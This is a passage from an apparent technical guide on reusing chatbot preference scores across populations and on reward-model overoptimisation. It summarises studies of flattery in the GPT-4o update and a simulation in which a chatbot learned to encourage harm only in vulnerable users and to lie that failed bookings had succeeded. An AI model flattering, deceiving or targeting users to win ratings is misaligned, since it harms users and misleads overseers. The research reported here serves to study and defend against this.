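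The simulated users also favoured perennial topics such as work–life balance and basic income, and avoided the abortion and immigration debates that real participants started. Their conversations were much more alike than those of real people, especially about emotional wellbeing. The simulator, GPT-4o, is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. But a team that uses a simulator to stand in for a group should first test it on pairs where real members of that group disagreed with everyone else, because a simulator that only reproduces the average opinion will fail on those pairs.

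## Correcting a score for a different user population

A team often has judgments from one group of people, the source population, but wants to know what another group, the target population, would think. Whether it can correct for the difference depends on how the two populations differ. Under *covariate shift*, the target has a different mix of people or content, but similar people still judge similar content the same way. The team can correct for this if it recorded the relevant traits and every group in the target also appears in the source. Under *preference shift*, people with the same recorded traits judge the same content differently in the two populations. The team then needs new judgments from the target, because the source judgments don't measure its preferences.

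### Weighting the raters

Suppose 1,000 raters judge a chatbot's replies. Of these, 80% are young and 20% are old, and 70% of the young and 50% of the old approve. The product's users are 40% young and 60% old. The raw and corrected estimates of approval are

raw: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

weighted: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%

To get the second figure, the team weights each rater by their group's share of the target divided by its share of the source. The weight is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for young raters and 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for old ones. Survey researchers call this post-stratification. The team can do it only if it knows which group each rater belongs to, which is one reason *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends recording raters' characteristics.

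Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because it now depends heavily on the 200 older raters. The usual measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500

The 1,000 raters therefore give about the same margin of error, ±4.3 points, as 500 randomly chosen users of the product. If the team hasn't collected the judgments yet, hiring these raters saves money only when a user's judgment costs more than twice as much as a rater's. Surveying the 500 users also means the team wouldn't have to assume that users agree with raters of the same age.

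With less overlap, the effective sample size falls sharply. If only five of the 1,000 raters were old, each would have a weight of 120 and the effective sample size would be about 14. If none were old, no weight could represent them. Adding traits makes gaps more likely, since ten yes-or-no traits divide people into 1,024 groups. A team should therefore weight only on traits that affect judgments. *PEBS* (2026) points out that a team can test whether they do. Raters use PRISM's 0–100 scale differently, and a researcher can estimate how each person uses it, then compare the variation between demographic groups with the variation within them. If nearly all the variation is within groups, weighting on those demographics will change little.

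Now suppose that older users of the product approve of only 40% of replies, while older raters approve of 50%. True approval is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%. The weighted estimate is still 58%, and its 95% interval, from about 54% to 62%, excludes the true value. An analyst could not detect this error from the raters' judgments.

A preference shift like this may be a covariate shift in a trait that nobody recorded. Perhaps older people who are confident with computers approve 60% of the time and those who aren't approve 30% of the time. If two thirds of the older raters are confident but only one third of the older users are, approval is 50% among the raters and 40% among the users. If the team had asked about confidence with computers, it could have corrected the estimate by weighting. Alternatively, the older users may simply want something different, which the team can learn only by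 asking them.

### The doubly robust estimator

Weighting by age is easy because age has few categories, but the team also has to account for the mix of prompts and replies, which is harder because they are text. Some raters also skip items, perhaps the most sensitive ones. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by combining a model that predicts ratings with a set of weights.

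They first train the prediction model on the source ratings. Its inputs are the rater's traits, the content and a *persona rating*, which is the rating a language model gives when told to answer as a person with those traits. A team could add its preference score as another input. Training determines how much the persona ratings affect the prediction, so they don't have to be accurate.

The weight of each completed source rating is

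weight = (frequency in the target ÷ frequency in the source) ÷ chance of completing the rating

Here "frequency" means how common that combination of rater and content is. An older rater in the example has a weight of 3, but if only half of the older raters finish the task, those who do have a weight of 6. Skipped ratings have a weight of zero. The final estimate is

estimate = mean prediction in the target + mean of (weight × residual) in the source

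This is the formula for correcting a calibrated score with its mean residual, except that the residuals need weights because they come from a population other than the target one. Guerdan and colleagues use the five-way split described earlier for both the prediction model and the weights.

The method is *doubly robust* because the estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right. In the age example, the correct predictions are 70% and 50%, the correct weights are 0.5 and 3, and the true answer is 58% if there is no preference shift:

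| Predictions (young, old) | Weights (young, old) | Mean prediction in target | Weighted mean residual | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right: 70%, 50% | Wrong: 1, 1 | 58% | 0 | 58% |
| Wrong: 66%, 66% | Right: 0.5, 3 | 66% | −8 | 58% |
| Wrong: 66%, 66% | Wrong: 1, 1 | 66% | 0 | 66% |
| Halfway: 68%, 58% | Halfway: 0.75, 2 | 62% | −2 | 60% |

When the predictions are right, the residuals average zero in both age groups, so the weights don't matter. When the weights are right, the weighted residuals measure exactly how far off the predictions are in the target population. In the last row, the halfway predictions or the halfway weights alone would give 62%, halving the original 8-point error. Using both leaves a quarter of the original error, because the remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the predictions and the weights. For valid confidence intervals in large samples,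 Guerdan and colleagues need this product to shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size. Two mediocre models can meet this condition together even if neither is accurate enough alone.

The weights are the harder part to learn. The obvious approach is to train one model for the frequency ratio and another for the chance of completion, then divide. But when the estimated chance of completion is small, a slight error in it changes the weight a lot. Guerdan and colleagues instead train a single network to produce the weight directly, by minimising what they call a Riesz loss:

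loss = mean of (completed × weight²) in the source − 2 × mean weight in the target

If all the older raters finish, their part of this loss is 0.2w² − 2 × 0.6w, which is lowest at w = 3. If half of them finish, that part is 0.1w² − 1.2w, which is lowest at w = 6. The network learns the right weights without estimating the two frequencies. The researchers reduced each prompt and reply to 15 numbers to make the text manageable.

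They tested the estimator on three datasets, varying how much the source differed from the target and how many ratings were missing. The first was entirely simulated, and the method's intervals there nearly always contained the true average. The second used 1,000 conversations from PRISM, with GPT-5 playing the human raters, so it tests the statistics and not whether personas resemble people. The third used real people's safety ratings of 300 conversations from a dataset called DICES. For PRISM and DICES, source and target differed in both the content and the raters' demographics. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true target average on these two datasets, averaged over many degrees of shift:

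| Method | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the source ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% |
| Prediction model alone | 2% | 4% |
| Weights alone | 0% | 7% |
| Best prediction-powered method, no weights | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two models | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 93% | 86% |

Some of the failures in the top rows were small in absolute terms. On PRISM's 100-point scale, the plain average of the source ratings was off by 1.3 points and the doubly robust estimate by 0.5, though the plain average's intervals were too narrow to cover its error. On DICES's four-point scale, the correction reduced the error from 0.10 to 0.02. A team choosing between versions that differ by ten points on a 100-point scale wouldn't need this method, but a team that has to report a precise score might.

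Weighting alone was off by 25 points on PRISM, far worse than no correction. One likely reason is that nothing forced the estimated weights to average 1. If they average 0.7, an average rating of 70 becomes 49. In the doubly robust formula, the weights multiply only the residuals, which are much smaller than the ratings, so the same mistake changes the estimate much less. A team that uses weights alone should at least divide the weighted sum of the ratings by the sum of the weights.

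On DICES, even the best method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time. The method reached 95% coverage on both PRISM and DICES only when the shift was moderate and the persona ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ones. On DICES, that correlation was 0.23 for GPT-4o mini's persona ratings and 0.43 for GPT-5's, though coverage with several models was about as good as with artificial ratings at 0.6. Guerdan and colleagues also assume no preference shift, and that raters skip items only for reasons captured by the recorded traits and content. If people skip the replies they dislike most, the weights won't correct for it.

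In the DICES experiment, differences in content contributed more to the measured shift than differences in who the raters were. Content is also easier to fix, because the team can usually take prompts from the target population and have its existing raters judge the replies. The team then has to correct only for the mix of raters.

### PAIR

Besides correcting an average, a team may want to correct the score itself so that it always reflects the target population's preferences. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) do this in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* by copying labels from underrepresented groups until the training data match the population.

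In their example, the population is half type A and half type B, but each item has labels from six type A people and three type B people. The post-stratification weights are 0.5 / (2/3) = 0.75 for A and 0.5 / (1/3) = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the method keeps one copy of every A label and two of every B label. Any model can then train on the enlarged dataset without changes to its software. A team that trains its own reward model can get much the same effect by multiplying each comparison's loss by the rater's weight, which avoids rounding to whole copies.

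Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets that people had marked as offensive or not. They made type A people less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive and type B people more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. They trained language models on a balanced set of labels, on two unbalanced sets and on a set balanced by PAIR. As the gap between the types grew, the models trained on unbalanced data predicted probabilities less accurately, while the models trained on PAIR data stayed about as accurate as those trained on balanced data. But F1, a common measure of how well a model's yes-or-no verdicts match the labels, was almost the same for all the models.

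If 50% of type A people and 90% of type B people find a tweet offensive, the true share in an evenly split population is 70%. A rater pool with twice as many A's as B's gives 63%. The majority verdict is still "offensive", but the estimated share is 7 points too low. A team could therefore check whether its verdicts are accurate, find no problem and still report the wrong level of approval. Comparisons between two similar chatbot versions are more sensitive because most are close to 50%, where a shift of 7 points can reverse the verdict.

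PAIR didn't clearly help with hate speech, which appeared in only about 17% of the original labels. It looked more promising on the tweets people disagreed about most. The simulation also favors the method, because the researchers knew everyone's type and made the types differ by the same amount on nearly every tweet. People within real demographic groups disagree with one another, so balancing the groups will correct less of the error.

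Copying labels doesn't add information. The nine original labels become twelve, but their effective number is 12² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 8. The team should calculate margins of error from the original people, not from the rows in the enlarged dataset. It should also set aside its test items before copying any labels, or copies of the same label may end up in both training and test data.

### When people with different aims write different prompts

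Matching the share of each group isn't enough if the groups also ask about different things. If younger raters judge only answers about coding and older raters judge only answers about health, the data cover both ages and both topics but don't show how older raters view coding answers. This can easily happen when people judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves, as on public comparison sites and in product logs.

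*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) calls it confounding when a person's aim affects both the prompt and the judgment. Medical experts, for instance, ask about niche topics, get replies full of jargon and like them. A reward model trained on these data may learn that people who ask about niche topics want jargon. It will then give high scores to replies that a patient with a rare disease can't understand.

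To measure the damage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used Anthropic's public preference data. Its helpfulness comparisons come from prompts that ask for help, and its harmlessness comparisons come from prompts that try to provoke harmful replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as how harmless the replies to ordinary requests are. These labels let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar control how often the aim of a judgment (helpfulness or harmlessness) matched the type of prompt in the 30,000 training comparisons. They gave the reward models the aim of each judgment but not the type of prompt.

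The simplest model takes the aim as an additional input. The most elaborate one has a separate output for each aim and trains against an adversary, a second network that tries to guess the aim from the model's internal representation of the text. The reward model learns to make that guess difficult, which removes information about the type of prompt, since prompt type and aim go together in the training data. The table shows both models' accuracy on new comparisons:

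| Training data in which aim matches prompt type | Simple model, matching pairs | Simple model, mismatched pairs | Adversarial model, matching pairs | Adversarial model, mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

An ordinary held-out test would be misleading here because nearly all its pairs would be matching ones. As the link between aim and prompt tightens, accuracy rises on matching pairs but falls almost to chance on mismatched pairs. The adversarial model does better on mismatched pairs if the training data includes some. If it includes none, the adversarial model does slightly worse than the simple model, because there is no way to tell from the training data which differences come from the aim and which from the prompt.

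Better data therefore help more than a better architecture. Making 10% of the 30,000 comparisons mismatched raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched pairs from 53.5% to 58.9%. A team can get such comparisons by giving raters prompts that other people wrote, ideally assigned at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking people why they made their choices, because a team usually doesn't know the aims of the people in a real log. Their experiment assumed that these aims were known and used synthetic mismatched labels, so the gain may be larger or smaller with real users.

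The same difficulty arises when two qualities of a reply nearly always occur together. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar rewarded replies for truthfulness and for following instructions, giving the latter three times the weight. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training pairs, then tested the reward models on pairs in which one reply was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated qualities and 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. If a company's new chatbot version follows instructions well but makes things up, the older versions' replies used to train the score may include few examples of that combination.

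### Reward models that adapt to a group or a person

If the target population does have different preferences, the team can train a reward model for it or use one that adapts to new people. These approaches differ greatly in how much data they need from the target population.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models for seven countries in the PRISM data, each with more than 20 participants. Each model started as a general reward model and was trained further on one country's comparisons. The method emphasises pairs on which the country's participants and the general model differ slightly. It drops pairs on which they clearly agree and gives little weight to those on which they strongly disagree, since these may be mistakes or extreme views. With the basic settings, a pair has a weight of 0.61 if the general model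 scored the rejected reply 0.5 higher than the chosen one, and 0.05 if the difference was 3.

| Average accuracy across seven countries | Small OpenAssistant model | Larger Tülu 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Further training on all the country's pairs | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Training only on pairs where the two disagree | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Best version of the new method | 63.4% | 63.0% |

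Training on a country's data helped the weaker model but barely changed the stronger one. The baselines don't include a model trained on other countries' PRISM data, so the gains may come from learning what PRISM conversations are like rather than what Chileans or Israelis prefer. Collecting only "distinctive" preferences is risky, as the third row shows, because a model trained only on disagreements learns to contradict the majority even where the country agrees with it.

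Oh and colleagues describe the method as data-efficient because it discards between half and two thirds of the comparisons. This saves computing time but not raters' time, since the team must collect every comparison before it can tell which to discard. They also caution that people within a country differ and that all the data were in English.

*TIGER* (2026) includes the control missing from the country experiment. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas. A reward model trained on each researcher's own ratings predicted that researcher's preferences better than models trained on anyone else's. With that much data, a personal model learns something specific to the person, but few users of a product will rate 2,000 replies.

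At the other extreme, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, need only a handful of choices. They train a model on many people's choices. To predict what a new person will choose, they put some of that person's earlier choices in the model's input, without any further training. They tested this on 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks, treating a small group of them as new:

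| Choices given to the model | Accuracy for new people, choices only | Accuracy for new people, choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times help because people decide faster when they have a strong preference. One quick choice therefore gives information about strength that would otherwise take many repeated choices. Sun and colleagues prove that, without response times, their simplified one-layer model stays biased for some new people however many choices it gets. They conclude that adapting from choices alone is impossible, but the proof covers only that model. With enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model can recover the strength of preferences from choices alone.

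The method also used more data than the table shows. Each participant had already rated every snack from −10 to 10, and the model used these ratings to describe the options. Chatbot users don't rate the possible replies in advance, and their response times would also depend on reply length and reading speed. The approach is worth testing on chatbot replies, but this experiment doesn't show that 16 comparisons would be enough in that setting.

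| Method | Data from the target population | Can it handle preference shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, PAIR or the doubly robust estimator | Traits and prompts, but no judgments | No |
| Adaptation from a few examples | 4 to 16 choices per person, plus the snack ratings | Yes, in tests on snack choices |
| A reward model per country | All the comparisons by more than 20 people per country | Probably, but with little gain for the stronger model |
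| A reward model per person | 2,000 ratings per person in *TIGER* | Yes |

A team can combine a small number of comparisons from the target population with a large amount of older data instead of building a separate model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) does this by weighting each comparison according to the dataset the reward model is meant to serve. Unlike post-stratification weights, these weights can reflect the target population's preferences, because the target dataset contains that population's judgments.

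### Deciding whether to reuse a score

Before it applies an old score to new users, a team can work through four steps.

1. **Check the overlap.** The team tabulates source and target by the traits and topics that seem to matter, and looks for combinations that are common in the target but rare in the source. If the missing combinations involve topics, existing raters can judge target prompts. If they involve people, the team has to recruit some.

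2. **Weight the source judgments.** The team reports the effective sample size along with the estimate. If 1,000 raters shrink to 500, the result is still useful. If they shrink to 14, the team should stop and collect more data. For a mixture of traits and text, the doubly robust estimator is a better choice than weights alone.

3. **Measure residuals in the target.** The team asks a random sample of target users for judgments and compares them with the predictions, as in the residual test for a new system version. It should do this separately for each large group, because errors in different groups can cancel. A sample of 100 is often too small. In the age example, older users approve 10 points less often than predicted, but with 100 of them the margin on that gap is ±12 points, including the uncertainty from the 200 older raters. With 400 it is ±8, enough to show that the prediction is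 wrong.

4. **Reuse, refit or decline to report.** The team can reuse the score if the residuals rule out any error large enough to change its decision. A residual that merely isn't statistically significant doesn't do that. To choose between two versions, it should check the residuals for the difference between them, since shared errors cancel.

If the predictions are wrong for one group, the team can often refit only that group's predictions. Suppose 400 older users approve 40% of the time, while younger users approve 70% of the time, as predicted. The team can then combine the new judgments from older users with the old ones from young raters. If 40% of the new population is younger and 60% is older, the estimated approval rate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%, with a margin of about ±3 points. This corrects the estimated approval rate. If older users also rank replies differently, the team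 needs new comparisons from them to retrain the score, and should test it on comparisons not used in training.

For a group with neither overlap nor new judgments, the team should not give a figure, but it can still bound overall approval. If 10% of users belong to such groups and approval among the rest is 52%, overall approval is between 47% and 57%, before allowing for sampling error. If the decision would be the same at both ends of that range, the team can go ahead without the missing groups' judgments, but it shouldn't say that the new version works for them.

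## What happens when a system is optimised against the score

Even if the users stay the same, a score can stop being a reliable measure of quality once a team starts choosing outputs for their high scores. An output may score high because it is good or because the score overstates its quality, and choosing the highest-scoring outputs favours both kinds.

Suppose reviewers would grade a chatbot's replies at 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The preference score uses the same scale and equals the grade plus an unrelated error, which averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 10. Grades and errors are both normally distributed. Over ordinary replies, the errors cancel, so the average score equals the average grade. The chatbot then writes eight replies to each prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The largest of eight normal draws is on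 average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. The chosen reply therefore scores 50 + 1.42 × 14.1 = 70 on average, but its true grade averages only 60.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula:

expected grade = average grade + (score − average score) × grade variance / (grade variance + error variance)

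In the example, the last factor is 100 / 200, so half of the chosen reply's 20-point lead is real and half is error.

Selection has still raised the average grade by 10 points, and the team can correct the overstatement by calibrating the score. A curve fitted to ordinary replies would show that those scoring 70 deserve a 60 on average. Calibration gets harder as the number of candidates rises. The best of 1,000 replies scores 96 on average, and only about one ordinary reply in 1,700 scores that high, so a random outcome sample of 200 would probably contain no such replies.

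Errors that are rare in ordinary replies can also take over. Suppose one reply in 1,000 falsely assures the customer that the problem is already fixed. The score puts these replies above all others, but they deserve a grade of 20:

| Replies to choose from | Average score of the pick, no false assurances | Average grade of the pick, no false assurances | Average grade of the pick, with false assurances |
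|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 8 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 39 |

When the candidates can include false assurances, the average grade peaks at about 64 with around 60 candidates, then falls while the score keeps rising. Pushing the score past such a peak is *overoptimisation*. A random sample of 200 graded replies has an 82% chance of containing no false assurances, so an ordinary test would probably miss the danger. Training can do more damage than selection because it makes high-scoring replies, including false assurances, more common.

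### Overoptimisation curves

Tracing such a peak with human judges would take a huge number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a chatbot against each small model and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

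The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by how far the chatbot's outputs had drifted from those of the starting model. Their measure, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For picking the best of n replies, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.1 for 8 replies and 2.4 for 1,000. The gain in gold score followed two formulas:

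best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

A larger α makes the initial improvement faster, and a larger β makes the reward model's errors offset that improvement sooner. For best-of-n, the gain is highest at d = α / (2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

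Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because in the formula that assumes them, a higher score always means a higher expected grade. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model will keep rewarding length even after it stops helping.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. More comparisons than that gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help. Chatbot size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter chatbot gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold score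 peaked at almost the same drift for both.

Overoptimisation also affects chatbots trained without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation. Correcting for length during training did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

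Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and picked the best of up to 8,192 replies. The highest gain each reward model could deliver rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. A formula with ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but formulas in which the gain grows with M or √M fitted much worse.

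Their theory also gives a rule for how far to optimise: the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, a team with twice as many comparisons can therefore choose among roughly twice as many candidates. The experiments tested the height of the peak but not this rule, so a team should treat the rule as a starting point.

### More accurate judges, worse stories

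Gao and colleagues studied reward models that output a single number. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did a similar study with language models that compare two short stories and name the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on votes on Reddit stories. They then trained smaller judges on the gold model's verdicts and used these judges to train story-writing models. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned in writing first.

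At every size tested, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories more often than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, training with the immediate judges produced the better writer, according to the gold model. The average gap between the writers' best versions was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Similarly, training with an early version of one reasoning judge, which had 79.2% accuracy, produced a better writer than training with a later version that had 82.3%.

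In one run, a writer's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between training steps 320 and 460. Over the same steps, its rating from the gold model fell from 803 to 501, so the gold model should prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time. A team that checked only its own judge's ratings would have released the later, worse version. The two rating scales are separate, so only the changes are comparable.

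Earlier benchmark studies had found that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to training results. Raychev and colleagues extend this finding to judges that reason in writing and grade new outputs throughout training. They also found that increasing the judge's size still helped when the judge was already larger than the model whose outputs it graded. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the best judge was the largest they tried, with 14 billion parameters.

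Their evidence that immediate verdicts are better is weak, because the gold model also gives immediate verdicts and belongs to the same model family, Qwen3. Similar judges may simply have the same preferences. Raychev and colleagues asked a larger Qwen model to compare the two kinds of writer at their best, and it preferred the one trained with immediate verdicts in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

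A high gold score also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories by the writer model trained with immediate verdicts opened with the same line. Someone reading several of the stories would notice the repetition, but a judge that compares two at a time can't penalise an opening they share.

All of these studies use a model as the gold standard, so their curves show how well one model can stand in for another. Gao and colleagues point out that real training has a second source of error, the gap between what people choose and what they actually want. Their experiment leaves out this gap, which may well have mattered in the best-known failure of a deployed chatbot.

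### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI put the favourable test results ahead of the testers' unease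 and released the update.

OpenAI is less certain about the cause. Its early assessment was that the combined changes may have made the model sycophantic. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI doesn't say that the thumbs signal caused the problem by itself. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

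OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates.

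OpenAI's A/B tests measured, among other things, how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users gave, and OpenAI had also used these ratings to train the model. If users reward flattery, both the training and the tests will favour it, so a good A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly people reward agreement in three public datasets of human comparisons. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. People often favoured agreement most when the user was right. But when users made unjustified claims about morality or other people, Chatbot Arena voters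 favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Optimisation can enlarge a small bias like this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views. The researchers trained one small chatbot to satisfy each set of instructions and another to satisfy its opposite. A separate grader checked how often the chatbots agreed with users when they shouldn't. The average gap between the two groups grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3.0 points after 1,000. This effect is modest given that the values were chosen to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

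None of this directly tests OpenAI's explanation, because the datasets contain comparisons, not thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. But the study makes the company's suspicion about memory more plausible. Putting a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

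### Harm aimed at a few users

GPT-4o's flattery was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation that training on ratings can also produce harm that is much harder to notice.

Williams and colleagues had language models play a chatbot's users and rate its replies. They trained the chatbot, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with new ones. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful ways of getting good ratings. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with extreme political opinions. When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

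In the most worrying version, only 2% of simulated users gave the chatbot good ratings for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training favoured this strategy because it earned good ratings from both groups. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint.

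The obvious safeguards worked only partly. Conventional safety data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead began talking users out of booking at all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none when only 2% of users rewarded harm, because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

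Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows what a chatbot can learn from such users but doesn't measure how common they are. Later work makes the scenario more plausible but doesn't show that it has happened. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the 14 models with invented users and messages. The models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it. In the three preference datasets, real people also favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

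*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because Claude validated what the user already believed. Users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations favourably. Most of those who acted on a distorted belief still held it when the conversation ended. They had no reason to leave a thumbs-down, so a team can't rely on complaints to reveal this kind of harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) likewise found that people trusted sycophantic models more.

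### Defences

The most common defence is to limit how far the system can drift from its starting model, usually by subtracting a penalty for drift from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked no better than stopping training early, because the gold score for a given amount of drift was the same with or without the penalty. Raychev and colleagues found that a tight limit can greatly reduce improvement. When they weakened the penalty fiftyfold, their writer's best gold rating rose from about 360 to about 1,120. None of the penalties they tested was weak enough to do harm, so their results can't show where to set the penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of defences, adds that limiting drift doesn't repair a bad score. A team has to find the limit by having people judge outputs from several stages of training.

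The direction in which a generator drifts during optimisation can matter more than how far it drifts. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators trained on pairs of preferred and rejected images. Pushing a generator away from rejected images can also push it away from realistic ones. A reward for correctly spelled lettering is especially risky because it ignores the rest of the picture. Han, Liao and colleagues added a term that keeps the generator close to the preferred images. In a synthetic test, this raised the result from 0.63 to 0.90, but adding ordinary training on the preferred samples gave 0.86, so the simpler method is worth trying first.

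*Averaging several reward models* helps when their errors differ. In the example at the start of this section, averaging four models with independent errors would halve the standard deviation of the error to 5 points. The best of eight replies would then have an average grade of 62.7 instead of 60.1, and even a score with no error would raise it only to 64.2. But reward models trained on the same comparisons share many errors. If all four overrate replies that contain the false assurances, averaging won't correct that. *Helping or Herding?*, the study of reward-model ensembles mentioned earlier, concludes that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

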